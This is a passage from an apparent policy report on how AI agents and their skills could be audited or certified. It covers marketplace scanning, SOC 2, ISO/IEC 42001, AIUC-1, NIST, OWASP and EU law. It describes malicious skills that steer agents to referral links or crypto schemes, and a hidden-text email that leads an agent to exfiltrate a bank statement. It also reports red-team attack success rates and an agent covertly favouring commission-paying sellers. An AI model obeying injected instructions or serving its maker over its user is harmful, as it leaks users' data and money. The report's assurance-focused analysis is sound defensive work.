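| The system with a sandbox | 170 | about 820 | 30 of about 9,000 (0.3%) |

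With VirusTotal alone, a skill that passes is only slightly safer than one picked at random from the whole catalog. Someone who installs 20 random skills from those that pass has about a 27% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, compared with 33% without scanning. Cisco's default scanner lowers the chance to about 8%, but it also flags more than half of the harmless skills, making them unavailable unless someone clears them by hand.

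These rates come from different datasets, so the rows shouldn't be read as a ranking. Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 91% of the malicious skills in one study and 36% in the other, and it flagged 55% of the harmless skills in one and about 10% in the other. These gaps are probably due largely to which skills each study used, along with differences in the scanner's version and settings. The 55% comes from the smaller study, which had only 60 harmless skills, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 67%.

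The share of skills that are malicious is also uncertain. Koi's first audit implies that 12% of ClawHub was malicious before scanning began, while ClawScan rated 0.3% malicious in May. At 0.3%, Cisco's default scanner would catch 27 malicious skills in every 10,000 and flag nearly 5,500 harmless ones, so about one flag in 200 would be correct. If a registry keeps attackers away, a smaller share of its flags will be correct, even though the scanner is as good as before.

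### Five skills that got through

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace's scanning had not stopped. Two of them delivered programs that steal data from Macs. A third carried such a program, prepared in a way that evaded the scanners. Another security firm had disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

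Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five it found can't be converted to a rate. It also sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in finding them. Later, on June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA on screening, which may have closed some of these gaps.

The other two skills are more worrying for a certifier because neither relied on malware. One recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Each agent paid into the operator's digital wallet. The operator could buy a new token cheaply before the agents received theirs, then sell it at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

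The other, money-radar, offered financial advice to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Every time someone used it, its instructions had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a link that credited the publisher for referrals, and the agent was required to always use those links. A user who asked for the best bank for sending money abroad would get what looked like the agent's own advice.

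The publisher could replace the list at any time without changing the skill. ClawHub's daily scans would have kept examining the same files, with the same fingerprint, while the recommendations changed. A careful reviewer could, and perhaps should, have objected to the instruction to fetch advice from an outside site. But many legitimate skills fetch prices, weather or exchange rates the same way, and a reviewer can't tell from the files alone what the site will supply next month.

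### What a static audit can settle

A static audit works best on problems that are in the files no matter who runs them, such as a password in a script. The Hacker News cites an analysis of 3,984 ClawHub skills in which 283, about 7%, had critical flaws that exposed login details. ClawHub's own static analysis found what seemed to be exposed secrets in 1,219 skills.

Excess permissions are almost as easy to find if someone has decided what the skill needs. If a skill for comparing water filter prices requests permission to run any command on the computer, an auditor can object without knowing whether the skill's author is dishonest.

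An auditor can also look for missing safeguards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business agent that looks up customer records and sends email. Before anyone uses it, a scan could show that the email skill keeps no structured log, that nothing in the code lets a person approve a lookup, and that the skill has no signature or fixed version. This doesn't prove that the agent will misuse an address, but if it does, nobody will be able to reconstruct what happened.

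These gaps are common. Nian and colleagues draw on a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted whatever the model sent it without checking. The projects are mainly for developers and researchers, so the count doesn't apply directly to Muse or Dots. But a certifier could run the same kind of scan on any provider willing to share its code.

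For the shopping agent, a certificate could therefore state that a skill with a particular fingerprint contains no known malware or exposed passwords, requests permission only to read web pages, and has a valid signature from a named publisher. An outsider with the same files could check each statement. The statements would apply only to that version, since an update changes the fingerprint.

### Instructions with more than one meaning

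Now suppose the skill also contains the instruction "If the usual item is unavailable, order the best alternative." An honest author could easily write that. One model might choose the same filter from another store, another might buy a more expensive brand, and a third might stop and ask. The instruction could also lead to a bad order because of something the agent reads later, such as a product page where a stranger has described an item as the best alternative to every other product.

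A scanner could reject every instruction that leaves room for judgment, but few useful skills would be left. Even sending private data elsewhere can be legitimate. As Koc and colleagues point out, a skill that summarizes email has to deliver the summary somewhere. SkillSpector raised its data-leak advisory on 1,196 skills that ClawScan rated clean and 996 that ClawScan rated suspicious.

Using a language model as the scanner helps with obvious cases, but the user's agent may run on a different model that interprets the text differently. These differences can be large. Zhuang and colleagues tested their 91 malicious skills with several models available in early 2026. In the same simple harness, the attack succeeded 17 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75 times with Kimi K2.6.

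The harness also affected the results. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it blocked or refused 56 of the attacks instead of 30. But 33 succeeded instead of 17, because the agent got further into the harmful routines. The skills were the same in every run. OpenClaw users can switch models without changing any skill, so a verdict on what a skill will do would have to hold for models that nobody has tried it with.

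## What SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates attest

A skill scanner examines files, but businesses that buy software usually also want evidence about the company behind it, and many ask for a SOC 2 report. The report is an attestation about the company's controls, which are the rules and mechanisms it uses to prevent or catch problems, such as limiting who can open stored email or having a second engineer approve each change. Some AI companies also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

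### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2 examinations. The examinations are voluntary, and a licensed accountant has to perform them.

Suppose the small company that makes the shopping agent wants a SOC 2 report. Its managers first describe the system, including what it does, the software and people it depends on, and its controls. They also choose which categories the accountant will examine. Security is the base category, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026). The AICPA's trust services criteria set out what the controls have to achieve in each category. The accountant applies these criteria in light of objectives that the company states for itself, as TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization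 Controls 2)* explains, so a company that promises its users little has less demanding objectives to meet.

The accountant then examines whether the description is fair and whether the controls meet the criteria. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically 6 to 12 months, according to 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026). If the company introduced a second-approval rule on Monday, a Type I report dated that Friday could include it. For a Type II report, the company would have to show that its engineers followed the rule for months.

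The finished report contains the accountant's opinion and the company's description. A Type II report also lists the tests and their results, including any exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work as described. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that the examination doesn't lead to a certificate. Vendors promise "compliance," a term that accountants never use in these examinations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

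### Checking 25 changes out of 240

An accountant can't examine everything a company did in six months, so much of the work is checking samples, often of software changes. Under guidance the AICPA revised in 2022, nobody should approve or test their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*.

Say the company made 240 changes to the shopping agent during the period. The accountant gets the full list, picks 25 at random, and asks for records showing who wrote, tested and approved each one and when it went live. If one change went live the day before its approval, the accountant reports an exception and judges whether it is serious enough to affect the opinion.

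If 12 of the 240 changes had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all 12 about 26% of the time. If only one had skipped it, the sample would miss it about 90% of the time. Sampling is a sensible way to check whether a company usually follows its own rule, but it is unlikely to catch a single change that broke the agent.

The result also depends on what is on the list. If the company rents its model from a larger AI company, changes the larger company makes may never appear on the list. An agent's edits to its own tools, which Meta allows in Muse, may also be missing.

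An approved change can also make an agent less safe. Two engineers might approve a new model after it passes the company's tests, without noticing that it follows hidden instructions more often than the old one did. An accountant who sampled this change would find complete records and no exception, because the approval control had worked.

### The shopping agent in each category

For each category, the table gives an example of what an accountant could check for the shopping agent and what could still go wrong if every check passed.

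| Category | What the accountant could check | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Only four engineers can reach the servers holding users' mail | The agent, which needs access to the mail, copies a message into a stranger's web form |
| Availability | The company keeps backups and has practiced restoring them | The agent runs without interruption and keeps placing bad orders |
| Processing integrity | The payment code rejects any purchase that would take the month's total over $200 | The agent spends $190 on a five-year supply of filters |
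| Confidentiality | The company encrypts stored mail and deletes it when a user leaves | The agent quotes a confidential work email in a message to a seller |
| Privacy | Employees use and share personal data only as the privacy notice describes | The agent gives the user's phone number to a fake shop |

Processing integrity is the SOC 2 criterion that looks most like a claim about the agent's behavior. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria* gives the AICPA's definition, under which processing must be "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the company's objectives. An accountant can check payroll software by recalculating a few paychecks and comparing the results, but would have to know what the user wanted to check the agent's work.

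If an email contained a hidden instruction to buy a $150 gift card and the agent obeyed, the payment system would record a request from the right account, for the right amount and within the limit. If the company adopted the objective that the agent buys only what its user asked for, an accountant would need evidence about the agent's choices, but the company has little reason to volunteer for that scrutiny.

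The audit firm Linford & Co advised in April 2026, according to the State of AI wiki, that "auditors cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI", only on the controls around it. For bias, according to the wiki, auditors check whether a company tested for it, not whether the results were fair. For prompt injection, an accountant could similarly confirm that the company tests every release with hostile emails, but would not vouch for how well the agent resisted them.

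A SOC 2 examination can still include some direct evidence about the product. 7ASecurity, which sells penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system), says auditors require independent tests for several of the security criteria. If the testers also planted instructions in a mailbox that the agent reads, their findings would provide some evidence about how it handles such attacks. But the criteria don't set a maximum for how often such an attack may succeed.

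The AICPA is updating the criteria, which date from 2017. A draft published in October 2026 adds "points of focus", or matters to consider under a criterion, on prompt manipulation, model monitoring and AI governance, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). If approved, the new version would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027, though companies could adopt it earlier. It would be an improvement because companies would find it harder to leave prompt injection out of their controls, but the accountant would still be reporting on controls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also partnered with the company behind AIUC-1, a separate standard for agents.

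### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Unlike SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 was written for AI and leads to a certificate. The international standards organizations ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. According to the policy research center CEPA, companies that follow it must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The certificate covers these policies and processes, which together form an "AI management system".

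An auditor of the shopping agent's maker would look for a named person in charge of the agent, a risk assessment that includes prompt injection, and a record of how the company decided to handle that risk. The company might reduce the risk with a filter and accept what remains. If it assessed and documented that decision properly, it could keep its certificate even if the filter still let some attacks through.

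OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft are among the certificate holders. CEPA notes that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will always be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. It also notes that large companies have obtained certification for parts of their AI operations, so a person considering Dots would have to check whether OpenAI's certificate covers Dots.

Private certification bodies, not ISO, conduct the audits and issue the certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies. It requires their auditors to have technical knowledge of AI. It also forbids the bodies to advise their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or to conduct clients' internal audits under another name (ISO/IEC, 2025). In January 2026, Britain's national accreditation service approved the British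 Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

The companion standard requires certification bodies to have insurance or an equivalent, with a note that "this is not product liability". Under the same standard, anyone who wants to put a mark on an AI product has to follow separate ISO standards for certifying and marking products. A management certificate can serve as evidence in such a product scheme, to avoid repeating work.

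### Whether good controls make a better agent

Defenders of these audits can reply that a company which reviews changes, knows who is responsible and investigates incidents should release fewer bad agents, and fix them sooner, than one that doesn't. An outsider can check these practices in a few weeks, whereas nobody can test an agent on every email it might read.

The argument is clearly right for some harms. Restricting which employees can open stored mail directly limits how many can steal it. The link is weaker for prompt injection, because a careful company can follow every procedure and still lack a model that reliably ignores hostile text.

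Most of the evidence on either side is testimony. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company that uses the standards, told CEPA that they gave it "structure" for managing AI risk, security and privacy. That is a believable account of how the company works, but it doesn't measure how its product behaves. Trent (2026), by contrast, argues in *Compliance Is the Enemy of Security* that teams spend weeks assembling screenshots for auditors while serious weaknesses go unfixed because they don't fit a numbered control. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that audited companies have worse products.

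A convincing study would compare the rate of harmful errands at companies with and without SOC 2 or ISO audits. It would also have to control for how careful the companies already were, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek audits, and their products would look safer even if the audits did nothing.

Even with strong evidence that good controls make an agent safer, a buyer wouldn't know whether it is safe enough. If good controls halved the rate of harmful errands from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the user with 1,825 errands a year would still have about a 60% chance of at least one harmful errand, down from 84%.

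### When the reports themselves are poor

All of this assumes that someone did the audit. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of faking evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that the case reveals a gap between a vendor's report and its actual practices.

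According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the anonymous writer also claimed that Delve's audit reports were identical. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain similar wording but not fabricated evidence, which remains an allegation.

Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". According to the same article, an examiner in a hurry may rely too much on the client's word when more thorough procedures are needed.

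In May 2026, the AICPA alerted its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to SOC 2 examinations with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. It classes such work as "nonconforming", meaning it falls short of professional standards. Reviewers often can't spot the pattern from one examination, so those who see warning signs may now compare about five, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA gave no figure for how common this is. Firms in its program have a peer review only once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a careless firm could sign many reports before anyone compared them.

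### Readers and badge-viewers

A corporate buyer can read the full SOC 2 report, which gives it some defense against a bad one. The AICPA restricts these reports to people who know enough about the system to understand them. A bank's security team might notice that 3 of 25 sampled changes lacked approval and ask what went wrong. It might also see that the report leaves out the company supplying the model and request that company's report. If the tests look generic, the bank can reject the report or refuse to sign the contract.

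Someone choosing a shopping agent on a phone has none of these options. The product page might show a "SOC 2" badge without mentioning that the report is Type I, covers only security, or describes the company's older product. Even with the full report, most people would struggle to judge whether three missing approvals should worry them.

The AICPA also has a version for general readers, called SOC 3. The compliance vendor Agency describes this kind of general-use report as less detailed than SOC 2 and not widely adopted by business buyers. Publishing a SOC 3 report would let consumers see an accountant's opinion instead of a logo. But the opinion would still concern the company's controls, and the report would omit the detailed test results that a skeptical reader would want most.

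## Standards written for AI agents

A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company. Since 2025, several organizations have also been writing requirements for agents themselves. The most developed is AIUC-1, under which a particular agent can be certified.

The table compares it with the industry registry STAR for AI, work at NIST, a list of risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP, two European laws, and proposals from Consumer Reports, the American nonprofit that tests products.

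| Scheme | What it covers | Evidence | How often | For consumers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | Documents, settings, logs and simulated attacks | Yearly audit, tests at least every three months | No | In use |
| STAR for AI | A company's AI controls | The company's own answers, or an outside audit | Audits at least yearly | No | In use |
| NIST's agent work | Identity, permissions and security controls | None (guidance) | No schedule | No | Proposals from 2025 and 2026 |
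| OWASP's list | Ten risks of agents | None (a list) | No schedule | No | Published December 2025 |
| AI Act standards | High-risk AI systems | The provider's documents and tests | Again after a "substantial modification" | Indirectly | First draft released for comment in October 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of software and devices | The maker's own assessment, or an outside one for some products | Again after a "substantial modification" | Yes | Law, with most duties from December 2027 |
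| Loyal agents | Whether an agent serves its user | Research | No schedule | Yes | Proposals |

### The six domains of AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response includes the standard as of July 15, when it had 51 active requirements in six domains.

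| Domain | Requirements | What one of them would mean for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | The agent can open only the messages an errand needs |
| Security | 10 | Testers try to misdirect it with hidden instructions |
| Safety | 12 | Testers check whether it gives harmful answers or strays from its purpose |
| Reliability | 4 | The harness rejects unapproved tool calls and caps spending |
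| Accountability | 15 | The company logs the agent's actions and has a plan for leaks |
| Society | 2 | The company has the model developer's test results on cyberattacks and weapons |

Under each requirement, the standard lists controls that a provider "should" have and often others it "may" add. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's sales listing, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, but that count predates AIUC's July additions.

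Some of the controls a consumer would care about most are optional. A provider should cap transactions, but it doesn't have to make the agent get a person's approval for sensitive actions. Letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent is entirely optional, as are scanning skills for prompt injection and keeping logs that reveal any tampering.

This flexibility means two shopping agents could hold the same certificate even if only one had a stop button. The flexibility makes some sense for business customers, which can add their own approval steps or refuse to buy an agent without a stop button, but a household mostly has to accept the controls the provider built.

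### How an agent gets the certificate

The provider and an outside auditor first agree on what the assessment will cover. According to Sensiba, a US accounting firm that became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November 2026, the two sides define the agent, review how its parts fit together and decide what evidence the provider must supply.

The auditor then examines the controls. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part of the work as an "Operational Controls Audit" that covers governance, policies and processes. An auditor also looks at evidence from the running product, such as its settings and logs.

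AIUC runs the technical tests itself, then reviews all the material and decides whether to issue the certificate. The auditors are separate firms, but AIUC accredits them. This arrangement and its insurance business give AIUC several financial interests in the outcome.

According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, the whole process takes 4 to 10 weeks and the certificate is valid for 12 months. While the certificate is valid, AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

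In its submission, AIUC gives an example close to the shopping agent. An agent might attempt an unauthorized refund or call the wrong payment tool. The auditor would check the settings that restrict its tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, read restricted data or make decisions outside its role. The report would list the passing criteria, the problems found, the fixes and retests, and the remaining risk.

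For the shopping agent, this work could establish that the $200 limit is in the harness or the payment service and not just in the system instructions. It would also provide some evidence of whether a stranger's email could trigger a purchase. This is an improvement on a SOC 2 examination, which doesn't have to include either result.

In AIUC's example, though, the financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone choosing a phone app isn't equipped to make that judgment.

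### Six requirements for outside tests

Six of the 51 requirements call for tests by a third party. These tests cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, risks the customer has defined, invented facts, misuse of tools, and attacks such as prompt injection. For the other 45, the provider mainly has to show that it has a policy, safeguard or record.

LRQA, an assurance firm that has partnered with AIUC, describes testing with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. That is far more than an app store reviewer could try by hand. But how much a few thousand passed tests prove depends on the rate of harm a certificate is supposed to rule out, and the requirements don't set a maximum rate. They also don't set a number of attempts, so two agents could face very different amounts of testing.

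The quality of the evidence varies by domain. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. This seems right for society, because the core evidence there is the model developer's own test results. It is less true of safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests every three months.

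Testing every three months, the minimum, can also leave a new feature without outside testing for weeks. If AIUC had tested Dots at its launch in September and again three months later, it would not have tested the wallet, which OpenAI added in November, until late December. AIUC-1 does require providers to run their own tests before major changes, but a buyer who wants outside evidence would still have to wait for the next round.

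Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A consumer would need the provider to publish the quarterly results.

AIUC also revises the standard about every quarter. Early in 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. Frequent revision makes sense when attacks change quickly, but "AIUC-1 certified" can then refer to different requirements in March and September. A certificate should therefore name the release of the standard as well as the agent.

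### The new certification with the AICPA

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance. According to Bramwell, the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

The two halves complement each other fairly well. An accountant can check whether engineers followed the approval rule before replacing a model, while AIUC can test how the agent with the new model responds to hostile emails. A business customer could get both kinds of evidence without arranging separate projects.

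But if each half keeps its current method, the tests will still cover only the agent the provider submitted, and neither half will give consumers an estimate of how many harmful errands to expect in a year.

### Who chooses what the certificate covers

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which agent to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and setting the assessment covers.

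For instance, the maker of the shopping agent could submit a version with the browser and payment tool but without the mailbox. That version might pass every test honestly. Most users would then connect their mailbox on the first day, and strangers could send text to the agent by email, a route the testers never tried. The product page could still display the certificate.

AIUC partly addresses this problem. Its scoping method takes account of an agent's abilities, design and setting to determine which requirements apply, so a vendor shouldn't be able to submit an agent that makes payments and skip the tests of tool calls. The auditor also reviews the design before the scope is final, which makes it harder to submit an obviously artificial version of the agent.

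AIUC's submission also proposes defining an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and has some autonomy to choose and carry out actions. It separately defines an "agentic system", which includes the tools, memory, permissions and human oversight around the agent. These definitions were suggestions for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but they show that AIUC recognizes the problem.

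The submission also recommends that financial institutions record an "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, data, tools, limits and conditions under which they have approved an agent. AIUC says a provider's certificates don't show whether a particular use is properly configured, and that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety.

This works well for a bank, which can compare the envelope with its own setup and order more tests if they differ, but it doesn't help a consumer who sees a badge and connects a mailbox. The scoping method determines which tests apply to the submitted agent, but it doesn't ensure that the submitted agent is the one most people use.

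### Certificates for business buyers

AIUC-1's users are mostly businesses. KPMG has had one of its AI products certified and joined AIUC's consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large US companies. It lists Fin, the legal assistant Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable among the other certified products. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends the certificate to organizations that want to reassure corporate customers, executives or board members.

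Consumers may still benefit. If a test demanded by a corporate customer leads a certified provider to fix a flaw that lets attackers steal email, the fix could also protect people who use the same agent at home. This depends on the two products sharing the relevant parts and settings, which they may not. For example, a business edition might require approval for every payment while the consumer edition doesn't.

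STAR for AI, the other large industry scheme, has a similar audience. It belongs to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit whose STAR registry lets companies publish evidence about their security. A company can start by answering a questionnaire about its AI controls, while a higher level requires outside assessment. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but an entry based on it alone contains only what the company reports about itself.

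The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for auditors relies heavily on other assessments. Under it, auditors of companies that build AI applications should check whether a SOC 2 report covered risks specific to AI and look for records of attacks by independent testers. The company should have an independent audit at least every 12 months, and again after significant changes. An auditor following this guidance could establish, without repeating the tests, that someone had tested the shopping agent.

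On June 30, 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to the registry so that enterprises could find providers with certified agents. Ordinary buyers can also search a public registry, but they may not know how to interpret an entry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* assumes a customer that assesses its suppliers, trains its users and checks its own policies, and few households do any of this for a shopping app.

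### NIST's proposals and OWASP's list

In February 2026, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, shared protocols and research on agent security. The initiative is a program of work, so an agent can't pass or fail it. Zeltser notes that NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk has no direct path to certification either.

The identity project is the part most relevant to the shopping agent. If the agent uses its owner's login, the mail company may be unable to tell whether the agent or the owner opened a message. If the agent has its own identity, the mail company can let it read receipts but not change the account's password, and can revoke its access without locking out the owner.

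NIST described the project in a concept paper, also in February, and invited comments until April 2. The paper focused on agents inside organizations, where an administrator can register each agent and decide what it may do. For a consumer agent, the provider, the mail company and the bank would have to agree on how to recognize the agent, and the user would need a simple way to set its permissions.

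NIST's other project adapts its catalog of security controls to AI through "overlays." An overlay is a set of controls chosen for one kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents that work together.

The distinction matters if the shopping agent hands the search for a filter to a second agent. The second agent could read a malicious web page and send back a manipulated recommendation, which the first might trust more than it would trust the page. An assessor would need to check the messages between the agents as well as each agent's permissions. Overlays could give assessors a common list of controls to examine, but they wouldn't show how often those controls fail.

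OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, is finished but has a more modest purpose. Its first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do, often through prompt injection. Other entries cover tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised add-ons, poisoned memory and people's excessive trust in agents.

The list gives developers and testers a shared vocabulary, and Zeltser reports that AIUC-1's controls map to it. The list also includes tool misuse that begins with an ambiguous request, such as the one that led to a five-year supply of filters. It has no separate entry for replacing a model with a newer one, though this can change how the agent handles every risk on the list.

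An "OWASP compliant" badge would mean very little, because OWASP's list describes risks and suggests ways to reduce them but doesn't set a passing score. One company could claim to have addressed prompt injection by adding a sentence to the system instructions, and another by running a separate check on every payment.

### What European law would require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers of these systems who choose to follow harmonized European standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. In October 2025, the European standards bodies released a draft of the first such standard, on quality management, for public comment.

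A shopping agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category, even if it could spend $200 a month. The standards may still influence good practice, but publishing them wouldn't oblige the company that makes the agent to get it certified. If the company added a feature that assessed users' credit, the agent could become high-risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more likely to apply. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including consumer products. It also covers remote processing that the maker designed or is responsible for, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The cloud computer behind a phone app like the one for Dots seems to qualify. A model that a small company rents from someone else might not, although the company would still have to take care when choosing outside components.

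The law requires makers to assess security risks, protect data and commands from unauthorized manipulation, and handle vulnerabilities after the sale. A hidden instruction that makes an agent forward private email arguably counts as such manipulation. An agent's own decision to buy too many filters probably falls outside the law, which concerns cybersecurity.

Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Products that comply will carry the CE mark, which European buyers already know from kettles and toys. But most products can be assessed for compliance by their own makers, so the mark won't necessarily mean that an outsider has tested the agent.

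The Act also defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. A security fix that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose doesn't normally count. Giving a shopping agent the ability to manage investments probably would count, because it would change the agent's purpose.

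A new model is harder to classify. The shopping agent would still buy the same household goods, but it might obey hostile instructions more often. The maker would have to test the new version to find out whether the change affected compliance, so it would need some of the evidence from a new assessment just to decide whether one was necessary.

The AI Act uses the same term a little differently for high-risk systems, excluding changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment. This exclusion could suit an agent that learns within stated limits, but it would be too generous if a provider could count "future model improvements" as a plan.

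### Whether the agent serves its user

Consumer Reports has been working with researchers at Stanford on what they call loyal agents. A loyal agent acts in its user's interest, much as a lawyer must act for a client, even when its maker would earn more from a different choice. A secure agent may not be loyal in this sense.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a water filter for under $40. Two shops sell the same filter, one for $34 and the other for $38, and the second pays the agent's maker an 8% commission. The agent buys the $38 filter, so the user pays $4 more and the maker earns $3.04. The agent has stayed within its instructions, used an approved tool and leaked nothing, and the logs are accurate.

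AIUC-1 addresses parts of this problem. Its requirements on harmful answers cover deception, and providers must disclose how they use customer data. It also calls for tests of risks the customer defines, which could include biased recommendations. But none of the 51 requirements mentions commissions or other payments that could influence an agent's choices.

The products that have the certificate help explain this omission. A business uses a customer service agent like Fin to answer the public. The business might reasonably want the agent to offer a discount only when a customer threatens to leave, while the person in the chat would prefer to hear about it immediately. In that case, the "customer" whose risks the standard addresses is the business, not the person talking to the agent.

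An assessor should be able to test one narrow form of loyalty, which is whether the agent favors sellers that pay a commission. The assessor could set up 1,000 errands, each with two equally good offers, and randomly choose which seller pays. An agent that ignored the payments would choose the paying seller about 500 times. If an agent chose the paying seller 560 times, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The assessor would have to test the whole product, because the bias could come from the model or from the order in which the harness presents search results.

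The assessor would also need to know the provider's real commercial arrangements, because a test with commissions wouldn't reveal that the provider favors its own payment service or receives a fixed annual fee from a store.

Broader loyalty is much harder to assess because people's interests aren't always clear. The user may want the cheapest filter, the brand they trust, or a reminder that the old one has three months left. An agent that bought the cheapest filter every time could pass the commission test and still serve some users badly.

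## Testing an agent against prompt injection

AIUC-1 requires outside tests of how an agent handles prompt injection, but it doesn't limit how often an attack may succeed. A limit would be hard to set because attacks on the same model can succeed almost never or well over half the time, depending on how testers carry them out.

### One email, step by step

A user asks a shopping agent to check their email and tell them when their water filter will arrive. The harness searches the mailbox and gets back four messages, three from the store and one from a stranger. The stranger's message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to copy the user's latest bank statement into a form on a website.

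The harness adds the four messages to the system instructions and the user's request, and sends everything to the model as one text. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as the latest version of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Programmers largely solved it for databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command. Language models have no such separation. The harness can label the email as outside material, and developers train models to give such material less authority, but the model reads the label and the email together and can still follow instructions in the email.

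If the model follows the injected instructions, it calls the mailbox tool to get the bank statement and then the browser tool to fill in the form. The harness carries out both calls because the user has allowed the agent to read mail and use the web. The attack requires no stolen password or malware.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user either. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's published report on the model's tests), Anthropic gives a similar example and points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

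### Why an audit would not find the attack

An auditor could read every line of the agent's harness and system instructions without seeing anything hostile, because the hostile text arrives later, as data, such as an email that a stranger writes months after the audit. A malicious skill is different because its instructions are in a file that a scanner can read before anyone installs it.

The auditor can see that the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send data out, but this is true of almost any agent that would be useful for shopping. To learn how often the agent would obey a hostile email, testers have to write hostile emails and run the agent on them.

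### How testers measure the attack success rate

Testers often give the agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing the day's mail, and hide a malicious task in something it will read. If the agent completes the malicious task, the attack has succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published results from a test of this kind. The center tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks and other settings developed at ETH Zurich. The model was then one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, but the strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time.

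The center's staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks and measured them on others, to check that they worked beyond the tasks they were written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. This reflects the extra effort put into the attacks, since the agent was no weaker than before. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the team hadn't used to develop them.

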